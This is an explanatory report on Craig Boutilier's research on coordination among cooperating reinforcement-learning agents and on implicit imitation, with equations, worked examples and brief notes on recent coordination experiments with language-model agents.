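# Craig Boutilier on multiagent coordination and imitation in reinforcement learning

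## Background: several agents acting in one environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a program, can learn to act well from the rewards its actions bring. Its basic theory concerns a single agent in its environment. Between 1996 and 2003, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and his co-authors studied what changes when other agents are present. They asked how agents with a common goal can settle on the same plan, and how a learner can benefit from watching a more experienced agent, an approach they named implicit imitation.

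Boutilier worked at the University of British Columbia from 1991 and moved to the University of Toronto in 1999, according to his page *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography*. He joined Google in 2015, and Google Research's page *Craig Boutilier* lists him as a Principal Scientist. The paper dates given here come from his publication list, *Research Papers available online*. He presented his model of cooperating agents in 1996 at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge. In 1998 he and Caroline Claus presented a study of how such agents learn at the AAAI conference. In 1999 he presented a planning method at IJCAI and, with Bob Price, a first paper on imitation at ICML. Price and Boutilier extended the imitation work to agents with different abilities at the Canadian conference AI 2001, and gave it a Bayesian form at IJCAI in 2003. They published a long account of the imitation work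 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) the same year. Also in 2003, Georgios Chalkiadakis and Boutilier presented a Bayesian approach to coordination at AAMAS, a conference on multiagent systems.

### One agent: Markov decision processes

All of these papers build on the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of step-by-step choice. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, define an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $R(s)$ for being in state $s$, and the probabilities $\Pr(s,a,t)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $t$. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it cannot predict with certainty where an action will take it. A policy assigns an action to every state.

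The process has no fixed end, so the sum of rewards could be infinite. Discounting keeps the sum finite by multiplying a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. In this setting an optimal policy always exists.

One classical way to find it is value iteration. Start with any guess $V^0$ at the values and improve it repeatedly:

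$$V^{n}(s) = R(s) + \max_{a}\,\Big\{\gamma \sum_{t} \Pr(s,a,t)\,V^{n-1}(t)\Big\}$$

A single application of this formula to a state is a Bellman backup. For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor outside a closed door. It gets a reward of 10 for each step it spends in the room beyond, where it can stay indefinitely, and no reward in the corridor. From the corridor, it can wait or push the door, which lets it through with probability 0.8. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and all values start at zero, the first round of backups gives the room a value of 10 and the corridor 0. The second gives 19 and 7.2, and the third gives 27.1 and about 15. Value spreads back from the room to the corridor, and the two values converge to 100 for the room and 87.8 for the corridor.

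The Q-value of an action is what the robot gets by taking that action now and acting well afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{t} \Pr(s,a,t)\,V(t)$$

In the corridor, pushing has a Q-value of 87.8 and waiting has a Q-value of 79, since waiting only delays the push by a step. An agent that knows its optimal Q-values needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest value.

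### Learning the probabilities

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown. Reinforcement learning addresses the same problem without knowing them in advance. Model-free learners, the best known of which is Q-learning, update their Q-values directly after each experience without estimating the probabilities. Model-based learners use their experience to estimate the MDP and then solve the estimate. Solving it again after every step takes a lot of computation, so Price and Boutilier use prioritized sweeping, an algorithm by Moore and Atkeson that performs a limited number of backups on the states whose values the new experience is likely to change most.

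The obvious estimate of a probability is a frequency. If the robot has pushed the door three times and got through three times, the frequency is 1, which is rash on three trials. Price and Boutilier start from prior counts instead. For each possible outcome $t$ of action $a$ in state $s$, the learner holds a number

$$n(s,a,t) = C(s,a,t) + P(s,a,t)$$

where $C$ counts how often the outcome has occurred and $P$ is a prior count that stands for what the learner believed before it began. The estimated probability is $n(s,a,t)$ divided by the total over all outcomes. With a prior count of 1 each for "through" and "still shut", three successes give 4 out of 5, or 0.8. These counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities: it records a best guess and also how firm the guess is. Counts of 4 and 1 give the same estimate as counts of 400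 and 100, but one more failure would move the first pair a good deal and the second hardly at all. Updating is trivial (add one to the right count), and with positive prior counts no outcome ever gets probability zero just because the learner has not seen it yet.

Good bookkeeping doesn't rescue a learner that always does what currently looks best. Suppose the corridor has a second door to the same room, one that opens 95 times in 100, and the robot's only push at it happened to fail. Its estimate for that door is now 1 in 3, against 0.8 for the first. So it keeps using the first door and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look inferior. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, picks an action at random a small fraction ε of the time. Boltzmann exploration instead favours actions in proportion to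 how good they look:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is high, the learner chooses almost at random. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, it increasingly chooses the action it estimates to be best. Designers usually lower $\tau$ over time so that the learner explores early and uses what it knows later.

### Several agents, one reward

Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, extended the MDP to teams. In a multiagent MDP, or MMDP, each agent has its own set of actions. At every step, all the agents see the state and each picks an action. Together these actions form a joint action $\langle a_1,\dots,a_n\rangle$, which determines the probabilities of the next state. All the agents receive the same reward from a single reward function, so their interests do not conflict.

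If a single controller chooses for all the agents and each joint action is treated as one large action, the MMDP is an ordinary MDP that value iteration can solve. That MDP can be large, since five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states the equivalence as a proposition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* The controller's MDP has the same optimal value as the team's best joint policy, and at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic. He adds that readers often read too much into this result, because it leaves open whether agents who choose separately will arrive at one of those optimal policies.

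In Boutilier's simple example, two agents each choose left or right. Both score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: right** | 0 | 1 |

A single controller can take either of the two joint actions worth 1. Agents that choose separately may fail to match, even if each knows the whole table and wants to do its part, because left and right each belong to an optimal joint action. If each agent picks by tossing its own coin, they match half the time, for an expected score of ½. Further reasoning doesn't settle the choice, because each agent has reason to go left only if it expects the other to go left, and the same is true of right.

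In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent can do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. The left-right game has three: both go left, both go right, and both toss a fair coin. The third is an equilibrium because left and right each score ½ on average against a partner who tosses a fair coin, so neither agent gains by switching. When a game has several equilibria, the definition doesn't determine which one the agents play. This is called the problem of equilibrium selection.

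In this report, a coordination problem is a state with several optimal joint actions, where agents choosing separately may each pick part of a different one. Having several equilibria is not enough to create one. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) vary the game so that matching on one action yields $x$ and matching on the other yields $y$. When $x$ is larger than $y$ and both are positive, both matches are still equilibria, but only one is optimal, and agents who know the payoffs can be expected to play it. When $x$ equals $y$, both matches are optimal, and the agents face a coordination problem.

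### Three remedies

Boutilier lists three ways for agents to coordinate their choices: communication, convention and learning. One agent can announce "left" before they move, but this requires a channel, time to use it, and an understanding of whose announcement counts if both speak at once. A convention is a rule fixed in advance, such as driving on the right, that picks one of several equally good options. Learning suits agents that face the same choice many times. Each counts the others' past actions, much as the robot counts the outcomes of its pushes, and responds to the pattern. Boutilier calls any such device a coordination mechanism. In 1996 he proposed applying it locally, at the individual states where agents face several optimal choices, so that they need not negotiate over whole policies.

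The lexicographic convention is the cleanest of these devices. It requires an ordering of the agents and an ordering of each agent's actions, and every agent must know all the orderings. The convention ranks joint actions by agent 1's action, breaks ties by agent 2's action, and so on, just as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. At each state, every agent works out all the optimal joint actions, finds the first one in this order, and performs its own part of it.

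In the left-right game with left ordered before right, $\langle$left, left$\rangle$ precedes $\langle$right, right$\rangle$, so both agents go left. The method also works when the agents must choose different actions. Suppose two robots meet at two passages, each with room for one robot. The optimal joint actions are $\langle$left, right$\rangle$ and $\langle$right, left$\rangle$. The first comes earlier in the ordering, so agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right. This result depends on the ordering of the agents, because a rule that mentioned only the actions, such as "take the earliest one", would send both robots into the same passage.

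The agents are guaranteed to act optimally. They all face the same rewards and probabilities, so they compute the same set of optimal joint actions. The set is finite and the ordering has no ties, so exactly one joint action comes first. Every agent finds that joint action and does its part. The same holds at every state, so the team earns as much reward as a single controller would, even though the agents exchange no messages while acting.

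The tie-breaking rule depends on several assumptions. The agents need the same model of the world and the same view of the current state, or their sets of optimal joint actions may differ. Two agents that are still learning may not agree that there is a tie if their Q-values differ in the second decimal place. Each agent has to know which one is agent 1, and the actions need common names, or at least a common order. Every agent also has to follow the convention and be able to count on the others to follow it. This is easy to arrange when one designer builds the whole team. Garrido-Merchán notes that a shared random seed could replace the tie-breaking rule. If both agents see the same coin toss, for example, they can both go left on heads. With either method, the agents share something before play starts that is not part of the game.

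Recent experiments with language models show that agents can fail to coordinate when they share the rule but not a common order. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to play small cooperative games, then paired programs written independently. Many of the models used lexicographic order without being told to. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and may guess the animal; a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Some programs put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. When Alice and Bob follow different conventions, every guess is wrong. Translation can cause the same mismatch, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

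Alice could have removed the wall between them, at a penalty of 5, and let Bob see the animal. Most of the programs did not take this safe option. But in another game, where the labels suggested only one natural pairing (A with 1, C with 2), independently written programs coordinated almost perfectly. The programs came from models that have since been replaced, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Hayler and colleagues also tried newer models in the cat-and-dog game, with the models choosing move by move. More reasoning effort led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to take the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol took it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

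Copies of the same agent should find it easier to choose matching actions, since whatever ordering occurs to one should occur to the other, but identical reasoning gives them no way to take different roles. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games without communication, telling each only that its counterparts ran the same model. On their scale, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on four types of two-player game, including plain matching. Several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the two players had to choose different actions, as in the two-passage problem. In team games with four or more agents and three actions, even the better open-weight models scored slightly below 0 on coordination. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest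 models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unknown how those models would do in larger groups.

Without a convention, agents can also plan badly before they reach the coordination problem. Suppose the left-right choice is one step ahead. Value iteration over joint actions assigns a value of 1 to the state where the agents make that choice, but if they choose by tossing coins, they can expect only ½. Every earlier state that leads there is overvalued as a result. A team might then pass up a sure reward of 0.8 for a 50% chance of 1. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, addresses this by including the coordination mechanism in the agents' planning problem.

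## Planning and learning when agents may fail to coordinate

Boutilier's 1999 method corrects the overvaluation that ordinary value iteration produces by enlarging the state. The agents track both the state of the world, $s$, and the state of their coordination mechanism, $c$, which holds the information about the past that their rule for choosing actions uses. If two agents toss coins until they match and then repeat the matching choice, $c$ records whether they have matched yet and, if so, on which choice. If they use fictitious play, in which each agent counts the others' past actions and chooses the best response to those frequencies, $c$ is the set of counts.

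Value iteration then runs on pairs $(s,c)$. One way to write the new backup uses $m(a \mid s,c)$, the probability that agents who follow the mechanism end up playing joint action $a$:

$$V^{n}(s,c) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} m(a \mid s,c) \sum_{t} \Pr(s,a,t)\,V^{n-1}(t,c')$$

Here $c'$ is the state of the mechanism after the agents have seen one another play $a$. This average replaces the usual maximum over joint actions only at states with a coordination problem. Under a lexicographic convention the values stay the same, because $m$ puts probability 1 on a single optimal joint action. Under a less reliable mechanism, the chance of failing to coordinate lowers the value of the state where it can happen and of the earlier states that lead there. The agents can then compare expected values to decide whether to engage in a coordination problem or avoid it.

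### Opting in or out

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give a small game where this decision matters. Each round, agent 1 decides whether the pair opts in or out. Opting out gives a reward of 6. If agent 1 opts in, both agents simultaneously choose $a$ or $b$, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't.

Agents that both choose at random earn 0 on average, so agents that look one round ahead would take the 6. But a long run of tens may make up for a few early failures to coordinate. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier report Boutilier's argument that agents in such games must reason explicitly about the odds and benefits of coordinating, the expected loss from trying, and the alternatives.

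The following calculation is an illustration with these payoffs, and its results are not Boutilier's figures. Let $d$ be the discount from one round to the next. Agents that have already matched earn 10 every round, which is worth $10/(1-d)$. Agents that toss coins have an even chance of reaching that position and an even chance of losing 10 and starting again, so the value $V$ of opting in satisfies

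$$V = \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{10}{1-d} + \tfrac12\,(-10 + dV), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{10d}{(1-d)(2-d)}$$

Opting out for ever is worth $6/(1-d)$. Opting in is better when $d$ exceeds 0.75.

Fictitious play behaves differently. Suppose each agent starts with a count of 1 for each of its partner's actions. In the first round neither has a reason to prefer $a$ or $b$, so they choose at random. If they match, each expects a repeat, and they go on matching. Suppose instead that agent 1 plays $a$ and agent 2 plays $b$. Agent 1 now expects $b$ and switches to it, while agent 2 expects $a$ and does the same. They miss again, which evens the counts, so they choose at random in the third round.

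At $d = 0.9$, a first attempt is worth $\tfrac12 \cdot 100 + \tfrac12(-10 + 0.9 \cdot 60) = 72$ if the agents opt out after a miss. If they try again instead, a second miss is certain, so trying again is worth $-10 + 0.9 \cdot 72 = 54.8$, less than the 60 from opting out. The agents should therefore try once and opt out if they miss.

| What the agents do | Value at $d = 0.9$ |
|---|---|
| Opt in, taking coordination for granted | 100 |
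| Opt in, tossing coins until they match | 81.8 |
| Opt in under fictitious play, stopping after one miss | 72 |
| Opt in under fictitious play, however often they miss | 68.1 |
| Opt out | 60 |

A policy that depends only on the state of the world cannot express "try once, then stop", because agent 1 faces the same state before and after the miss, and only the counts differ. Including the counts in the state solves this, but they can grow without limit, so the number of pairs $(s,c)$ can too. In this game it is enough to know whether the counts are tied, favour a match or guarantee a miss, but a larger problem may have no such short summary.

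Boutilier also illustrated the benefits of what he called mechanism generalization, presumably meaning that agents who have settled a choice in one state reuse it in other states that pose the same choice. Suppose the opt-in game alternates between two rooms, with $d = 0.8$. If coin-tossing agents treat the rooms as one problem, opting in is worth 33.3 and opting out is worth 30. If they must match separately in each room, they return to a given room only every second round, so the discount between visits is 0.64. This is below the threshold of 0.75, so they should opt out in both rooms. Reusing a choice can also lead agents to the wrong joint action, since two states may look alike but need different ones.

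### Learning the payoffs at the same time

Agents in the 1999 method know the rewards and only have to coordinate. Claus and Boutilier had looked the year before at agents that must learn both things at once, in games with a single state that the same agents play over and over. They compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner ignores its partner and keeps a Q-value for each of its own actions, which it moves towards each new reward $r$ by a fraction $\lambda$, the learning rate:

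$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a))$$

A joint-action learner sees what its partner does and keeps a Q-value for every joint action. To choose its own action, it estimates the probability $\Pr(b)$ that its partner will play $b$ from how often the partner has played $b$ before, as in fictitious play. It then values each of its actions $a$ at the expected Q-value, $\sum_b \Pr(b)\,Q(a,b)$.

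In a game that pays two agents 10 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, independent learners that explore uniformly at random learn nothing useful, because both actions have an average payoff of 5. With Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions that look better, chance early results favour one action, and both independent and joint-action learners soon coordinate. Over 100 trials, the agents settled on each of the two matches about half the time. Joint-action learners did only slightly better, although they had much more information. They average that information into a single value for each of their own actions before choosing, so the values they use are nearly the same as an independent learner's.

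Independent learners have no general guarantee of this kind, because each one's environment changes as the others learn. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) tested independent Q-learners in a repeated game where good play means taking turns at a high reward. With three agents, their coordination score was 59% below that of agents acting at random, though a standard measure of fairness in total reward remained high. Each agent pursued its own return, which is a harder setting than a team with one shared reward.

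Even with a shared reward, agents can settle on a poor joint action. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game shows how, with $k$ standing for a number below zero:

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$a_0$** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **$a_1$** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **$a_2$** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose each of the three actions expects $(10+k)/3$ from either risky action and $2/3$ from the safe one. The risky actions look better only if $k$ is above −8. At $k = -100$, their expected value is −30. Early exploration is close to random, so both agents learn to avoid the risky actions, which gives each more reason to play safe. They almost always end up with 2. As $k$ approaches zero, the agents increasingly reach one of the joint actions worth 10.

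The climbing game has only one best joint action, so it poses no coordination problem in the strict sense, and learners still miss it:

| | $b_0$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$a_0$** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **$a_1$** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **$a_2$** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The agents begin with $\langle a_2, b_2\rangle$, since these actions do best against a random partner. Agent B then discovers that $b_1$ earns 6 against $a_2$. After B switches, A discovers that $a_1$ earns 7, and they stay there. To reach 11, both agents would have to switch at the same time, and an agent that does so alone gets −30.

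Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that both kinds of learner will, with probability approaching 1, play some equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The learning rate must fall at a suitable pace, every action must have a chance of being tried at every stage, and exploration must fall to zero. They doubted the theorem's practical value in complicated games. Each later shift is slower as exploration fades, and a joint-action learner with a long record of its partner's old behaviour needs a lot of contrary evidence to revise its beliefs.

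Garrido-Merchán makes the stronger claim that learners whose choices are noisy select the risk-dominant equilibrium, and that more data, a larger network or longer training does not change this. In a game with two actions each, the risk-dominant choice does better against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. Suppose hunting a stag together pays each hunter 5, hunting it alone pays 0, and catching a hare always pays 3. Against a coin-tossing partner, hunting the stag pays 2.5 on average, which is less than 3, so noisy learners settle on hares.

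This result matters less for Boutilier's teams. Garrido-Merchán notes that the selected equilibrium also maximises the game's potential, a function that tracks each agent's gain from changing its own action. When all agents receive the same reward, that reward is itself a potential, and its maximum is the best joint action. The learners in the penalty game have a different problem, because their exploration fades before they can escape a suboptimal equilibrium.

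### What the best equilibrium costs

If the agents' caution is the trouble, one response is to make them optimistic. Claus and Boutilier tried three variants for joint-action learners:

- Optimistic Boltzmann rates each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated.
- Weighted optimistic Boltzmann multiplies that figure by the estimated chance that the partner will in fact do its part.
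- The combined strategy averages the optimistic figure with the ordinary expected value.

With $k = -10$ and uniform beliefs, an equal-weight average of an action's highest possible payoff and its expected value is 5 for a risky action and 1.33 for the safe one. The expected values alone are 0 and 0.67. In preliminary experiments with that penalty, the purely optimistic agents did badly because they had no way to choose between the two joint actions worth 10. Agents using the weighted or combined strategy reached one of these every time, and those using the combined strategy earned more reward along the way.

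Chalkiadakis and Boutilier objected in 2003 to this whole line of work, including Boutilier's own. Optimistic methods pursue the best equilibrium no matter how much reward agents lose while reaching it. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 10 every round is worth 200 in total, and a reward of 2 every round is worth 40. Two penalties of 100 in the first two rounds subtract 195, which is more than the 160 gained by reaching the better equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier had already acknowledged that agents who discount heavily might do better to stay with a poor equilibrium, but they thought the exact decision problem could be intractable and used rules of thumb instead.

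The Bayesian alternative takes that decision problem as its starting point. The agent's belief state $b$ contains the current state of the world, its probabilities over possible rewards and transitions, its probabilities over the partner's possible strategies, and as much of the history as it needs to predict the partner. Each action has a Q-value in the belief state:

$$Q(a_i,b) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Pr(a_{-i} \mid b) \sum_{t,r} \Pr(t,r \mid a,b)\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q(a_i',b')\,\big]$$

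The partner's action is $a_{-i}$, the resulting joint action is $a$, and $b'$ is the agent's belief after it has seen the outcome. Boutilier's 1999 method added the state of the mechanism to the state of the world. This model also adds everything the agent is unsure of. The agent needs no separate rule for exploring, because an action with a lower immediate reward has the highest Q-value whenever the information it brings, or its influence on the partner's later actions, is worth more than the reward lost.

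These equations can be solved exactly only in tiny cases, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. One looks a single step ahead and values each possible next belief as if the agent would learn nothing more. The other, called BVPI, samples a few possible models (five in the experiments), solves each, and adds a bonus to every action for what the agent might gain by learning that action's true value. If the best action seems worth 10 and the second best 8, learning that the second is really worth 13 gains 3, while learning that it is worth 9 gains nothing because the agent would still choose the first.

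They ran the penalty game 30 times with noisy rewards, a penalty of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95. Three optimistic methods reached a best equilibrium in nearly every run, but both Bayesian methods, BVPI and one-step lookahead, accumulated clearly more discounted reward. BVPI reached a best equilibrium in 25 runs, the safe equilibrium in 1 and no equilibrium in 4. One-step lookahead reached a best equilibrium in 14 runs and the safe one in 16. With a penalty of 100, Bayesian agents that had good prior information about the rewards reached the safe equilibrium in 22 or 23 of 30 runs, but far outperformed the methods that kept trying for the reward of 10.

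WoLF-PHC, a general learning algorithm by Bowling and Veloso, has no special mechanism for choosing among equilibria. With the penalty of 20, it still found a best equilibrium every time and earned more reward than the optimistic methods, and at a discount factor of 0.75 it also beat BVPI. These experiments therefore support the objection to optimism, but they also show that Bayesian methods were not the only way to address it.

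BVPI and WoLF-PHC differed more in the opt-in game. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier gave each agent's action a 5% chance of having the opposite effect, so agents that have agreed on a choice still fail to coordinate 9.5% of the time. They average 8.1, compared with 6 for opting out. At a discount factor of 0.99, BVPI found the optimal policy in 18 of 30 runs and WoLF-PHC in 1. At 0.75, BVPI found it in 15 runs and WoLF-PHC in 17. When Chalkiadakis and Boutilier raised the noise to about 11%, the average from opting in fell to roughly 6.1, making the two options nearly equal. WoLF-PHC then always opted out, while BVPI opted in 10 times at 0.99 and 13 times at 0.75.

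In a third game, the agents had to match on one action through a chain of five states before they earned any reward for it, while matching on the other action gave a small reward at once and sent them back to the start. BVPI learned the optimal policy in only 7 of 30 runs at 0.99, and WoLF-PHC rarely reached the end of the chain. The games were small, and each learner played only against another of its own type. The Bayesian agents also modelled their partners by simple counting, as if those partners had fixed habits, although they were learning too. BVPI took about 0.15 milliseconds per choice in the games with several states, 8 to 24 times as long as WoLF-PHC.

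### When agents see only part of the state

The main criticism of the MMDP is that it assumes every agent always sees the whole state. Two robots searching different floors of a building, for example, would each see only part of the state. Later models drop this assumption. In a decentralized MDP (Dec-MDP), each agent has its own observations, which together determine the state. In a decentralized partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), even the combined observations may not determine it.

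An algorithm can solve an MMDP in time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, but finding an optimal plan for a Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP over a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. On the usual assumptions, this means that the worst cases take doubly exponential time. These problems are harder because an agent can no longer base its action on the state alone. It must use everything it has observed and allow for what the others may have observed. With two possible observations per step and ten decisions, an agent can face 1,023 different observation histories. If it can choose between two actions each time, that one agent has $2^{1023}$ possible plans.

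Some planners make planning easier by letting agents communicate for a penalty. They compute when an exchange is worthwhile, and after each exchange every agent knows the full state again. Others treat simultaneous moves as if the agents moved one at a time, which reduces the computation for a single backup from doubly exponential to polynomial but lengthens the planning horizon.

The 1999 method requires the agents to agree on the state of the coordination mechanism as well as the state of the world. Suppose two agents using fictitious play both choose $a$ in their first round, but agent 2 misreads its partner's action as $b$. Agent 2 then switches to $b$ while agent 1 stays with $a$, and they disagree about the mechanism's state. Claus and Boutilier acknowledged that agents often cannot observe one another's actions with certainty, but did not explore this in their experiments.

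Agents that see everything can still face a tie, so better information would not remove the coordination problem. *DICE* (2026) argues similarly that existing methods for teams of language-model agents mostly govern what information the agents share, and leave open which convention they should adopt and why it should survive a disturbance. If the agents learn together without an explicit rule for selecting a convention, the one they follow can drift during training and never settle. The paper proposes adding an entropy term, which favours some randomness in the agents' choices, so that learning has a single dominant convention to converge on. The evaluation covers eleven benchmarks and measures stability as well as accuracy and cost.

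## How implicit imitation works when learner and mentor have the same abilities

Agents in Boutilier's coordination problems have to match one another's choices. The imitation model that Price and Boutilier set out in 2003 avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agents do not affect one another. A learner, called the observer, watches a more experienced agent, called the mentor, and uses what it sees to learn its own task faster. The mentor need not be teaching and may not know it is being watched.

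### What the observer sees and knows

Price and Boutilier call such a setting a noninteracting game. Each agent has a local state, the part of the world that matters to its decisions. Its local state and action determine the probabilities of its next local state, whatever the other agents do, and its reward depends only on its local state. Three robots running errands in an office fit this description if they can share a spot on the floor and don't compete for equipment. Each robot can then ignore the others and solve its own MDP. Price and Boutilier state as a proposition that no strategy would earn a robot more than the optimal policy for that MDP, however the others behave.

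An observer that knew its own MDP and had time to solve it would therefore gain nothing from watching. But a reinforcement learner starts without the transition probabilities, and the mentor's moves are evidence about them. The observer can use this evidence under four assumptions:

- It sees the mentor's state at every step, but not the mentor's actions. A state change does not reveal the action behind it, because a mentor on a noisy grid may try to go north and end up going east.
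- Both agents have the same set of possible states.
- For every action the mentor takes, the observer has an action with the same outcome probabilities, though it doesn't know which one. This is the case of homogeneous actions.
- The observer knows its own reward function, even for states it has never visited. Price and Boutilier argue that a designer can often specify what counts as success without knowing how the environment behaves.

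The model does not require the mentor and observer to share goals. The observer judges the mentor's actions by its own rewards, so a mentor with a different goal can still provide useful information, though Price and Boutilier expect more benefit when the goals are close. *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999), which introduced the model, required the observer to have every action the mentor has. The 2003 version requires only that the observer can reproduce the actions the mentor actually takes, in the states where the mentor takes them.

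Behavioural cloning, an older approach, fits a policy directly to a record of an expert's states and actions. It requires visible actions and assumes that the learner shares the expert's goals and abilities. In explicit teaching, the expert chooses its path to guide the learner. Price and Boutilier wanted a method that would also work when agents come from different developers and have no common protocol, or are competitors with no reason to help.

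### Adding the mentor to the value update

After each of its own actions, the observer records a state, an action and the next state. After each of the mentor's moves, it records only the states before and after, $s$ and $t$. It uses these pairs to estimate $\Pr_m(s,t)$, the probability that the mentor goes from $s$ to $t$, with either plain frequencies or Dirichlet counts like those it keeps for its own actions. Price and Boutilier call this step model extraction. It assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy, since the counts would otherwise mix different behaviours.

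The observer then adds one more option to the usual value update. This is the augmented Bellman backup:

$$V(s) = R_o(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{ \max_{a}\sum_{t} \Pr\nolimits_o(s,a,t)\,V(t),\ \ \sum_{t} \Pr\nolimits_m(s,t)\,V(t) \Big\}$$

$R_o$ is the observer's reward function, and $\Pr_o$ is the observer's model of its own actions. The last sum is the value the observer could expect from doing whatever the mentor does in $s$.

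The extra term matters because the observer's early estimates are poor. If all the probabilities were exact, the term would change nothing, because the mentor's action has the same effects as one of the observer's own actions and its value would already be in the inner maximum. Suppose the mentor and the observer have each passed through a state 20 times. The observer has seen 20 outcomes of the mentor's one action, but if it divided its own visits among four actions, it has seen an average of only five outcomes of each. The difference is usually larger, because an experienced mentor keeps returning to a few useful states while a learner wanders.

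For a worked example, let $s$ give no immediate reward and let the discount be 0.9. In nine of ten moves from $s$, the mentor has reached a state worth 10, and otherwise one worth 0. The observer has never acted in $s$, so it gives each of nine possible successors a probability of 1/9. One of them is the state worth 10 and the rest are worth 0. The two estimates are:

$$\text{mentor's move: } 0.9\,(0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0) = 8.1 \qquad \text{own action: } 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times 10 = 1.0$$

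The augmented backup gives $s$ a value of 8.1. The difference compounds along a path. If ten such moves in a row lead to the valuable state and every wrong move is worth 0, the mentor's record gives the first state a value of about 1.2. The uniform guess gives it a billionth, which is too small to guide the learner.

The observer still doesn't know which of its actions would produce the mentor's move. It has learned which states are worth reaching, but it must visit them and try actions there to find out how to continue.

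### Deciding whether to trust the mentor's record

The mentor may rarely or never visit some states. There, the observer's estimate of the mentor's move rests mostly on prior counts, and the observer can't make the mentor go back and supply more data. An estimate that is too high can therefore persist, since the backup takes a maximum. Price and Boutilier deal with this by comparing lower bounds:

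$$V_o^-(s) = V_o(s) - c\,\sigma_o(s,a^*) \qquad\qquad V_m^-(s) = V_m(s) - c\,\sigma_m(s)$$

Here $V_o$ is the value of $a^*$, the action that looks best to the observer, $V_m$ is the value of the mentor's move, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation that reflects uncertainty about the probabilities. If $V_o^-$ is higher, the observer ignores the mentor in that state and does an ordinary backup. Otherwise it stores $V_m$. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to uncertainty. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least $1 - 1/k^2$ of any distribution lies within $k$ standard deviations of its mean, so $c = 5$ covers at least 96%.

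Price and Boutilier calculate the variance of an action's value by multiplying the variance of each estimated outcome probability by the square of the resulting state's value, adding up the products, and multiplying the sum by $\gamma^2$.

For an outcome with count $\alpha$, where all other outcomes together have count $\beta$, the standard variance is $\alpha\beta/\big((\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)\big)$. If the mentor's counts in the worked example are 9 and 1, and the observer has a prior count of 1 for each of the nine successors, the standard deviations are 0.81 for the mentor's move and 0.89 for the observer's action. With $c = 5$, the lower bounds are 4.0 for the mentor's move and −3.5 for the observer's action, so the observer uses the mentor's value of 8.1.

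If the mentor has never been to $s$, the observer's estimate of the mentor's move is the same uniform guess, worth 1.0 with a lower bound of −3.5. If the observer has tried its own actions many times and found the best worth 0.5, its own lower bound is close to 0.5. This is higher than −3.5, so the observer discards the mentor's value, whereas taking the larger of the two estimates would have kept the false 1.0.

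The variance formula printed in the 2003 paper has $\alpha+\beta$ in the numerator where the standard formula has $\alpha\beta$, so it depends only on the total count. It gives an outcome with 5 counts out of 10 the same variance as one with 9 out of 10, although under the standard formula the first variance is nearly three times as large. This may be a misprint, and the main idea still holds because more observations still tighten the bounds.

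The test also treats the values of the next states as exact. It ignores the constraint that the outcome probabilities sum to 1, which makes $\sigma$ too large when all the values are positive. In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* (2001), Price and Boutilier describe the variance as a conservative overestimate and the bounds as crude but good enough to suppress the mentor's influence where they should. The test also makes an all-or-nothing choice at each state. In *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2003), they instead let the learner combine its prior knowledge, its own experience and its observations of experts.

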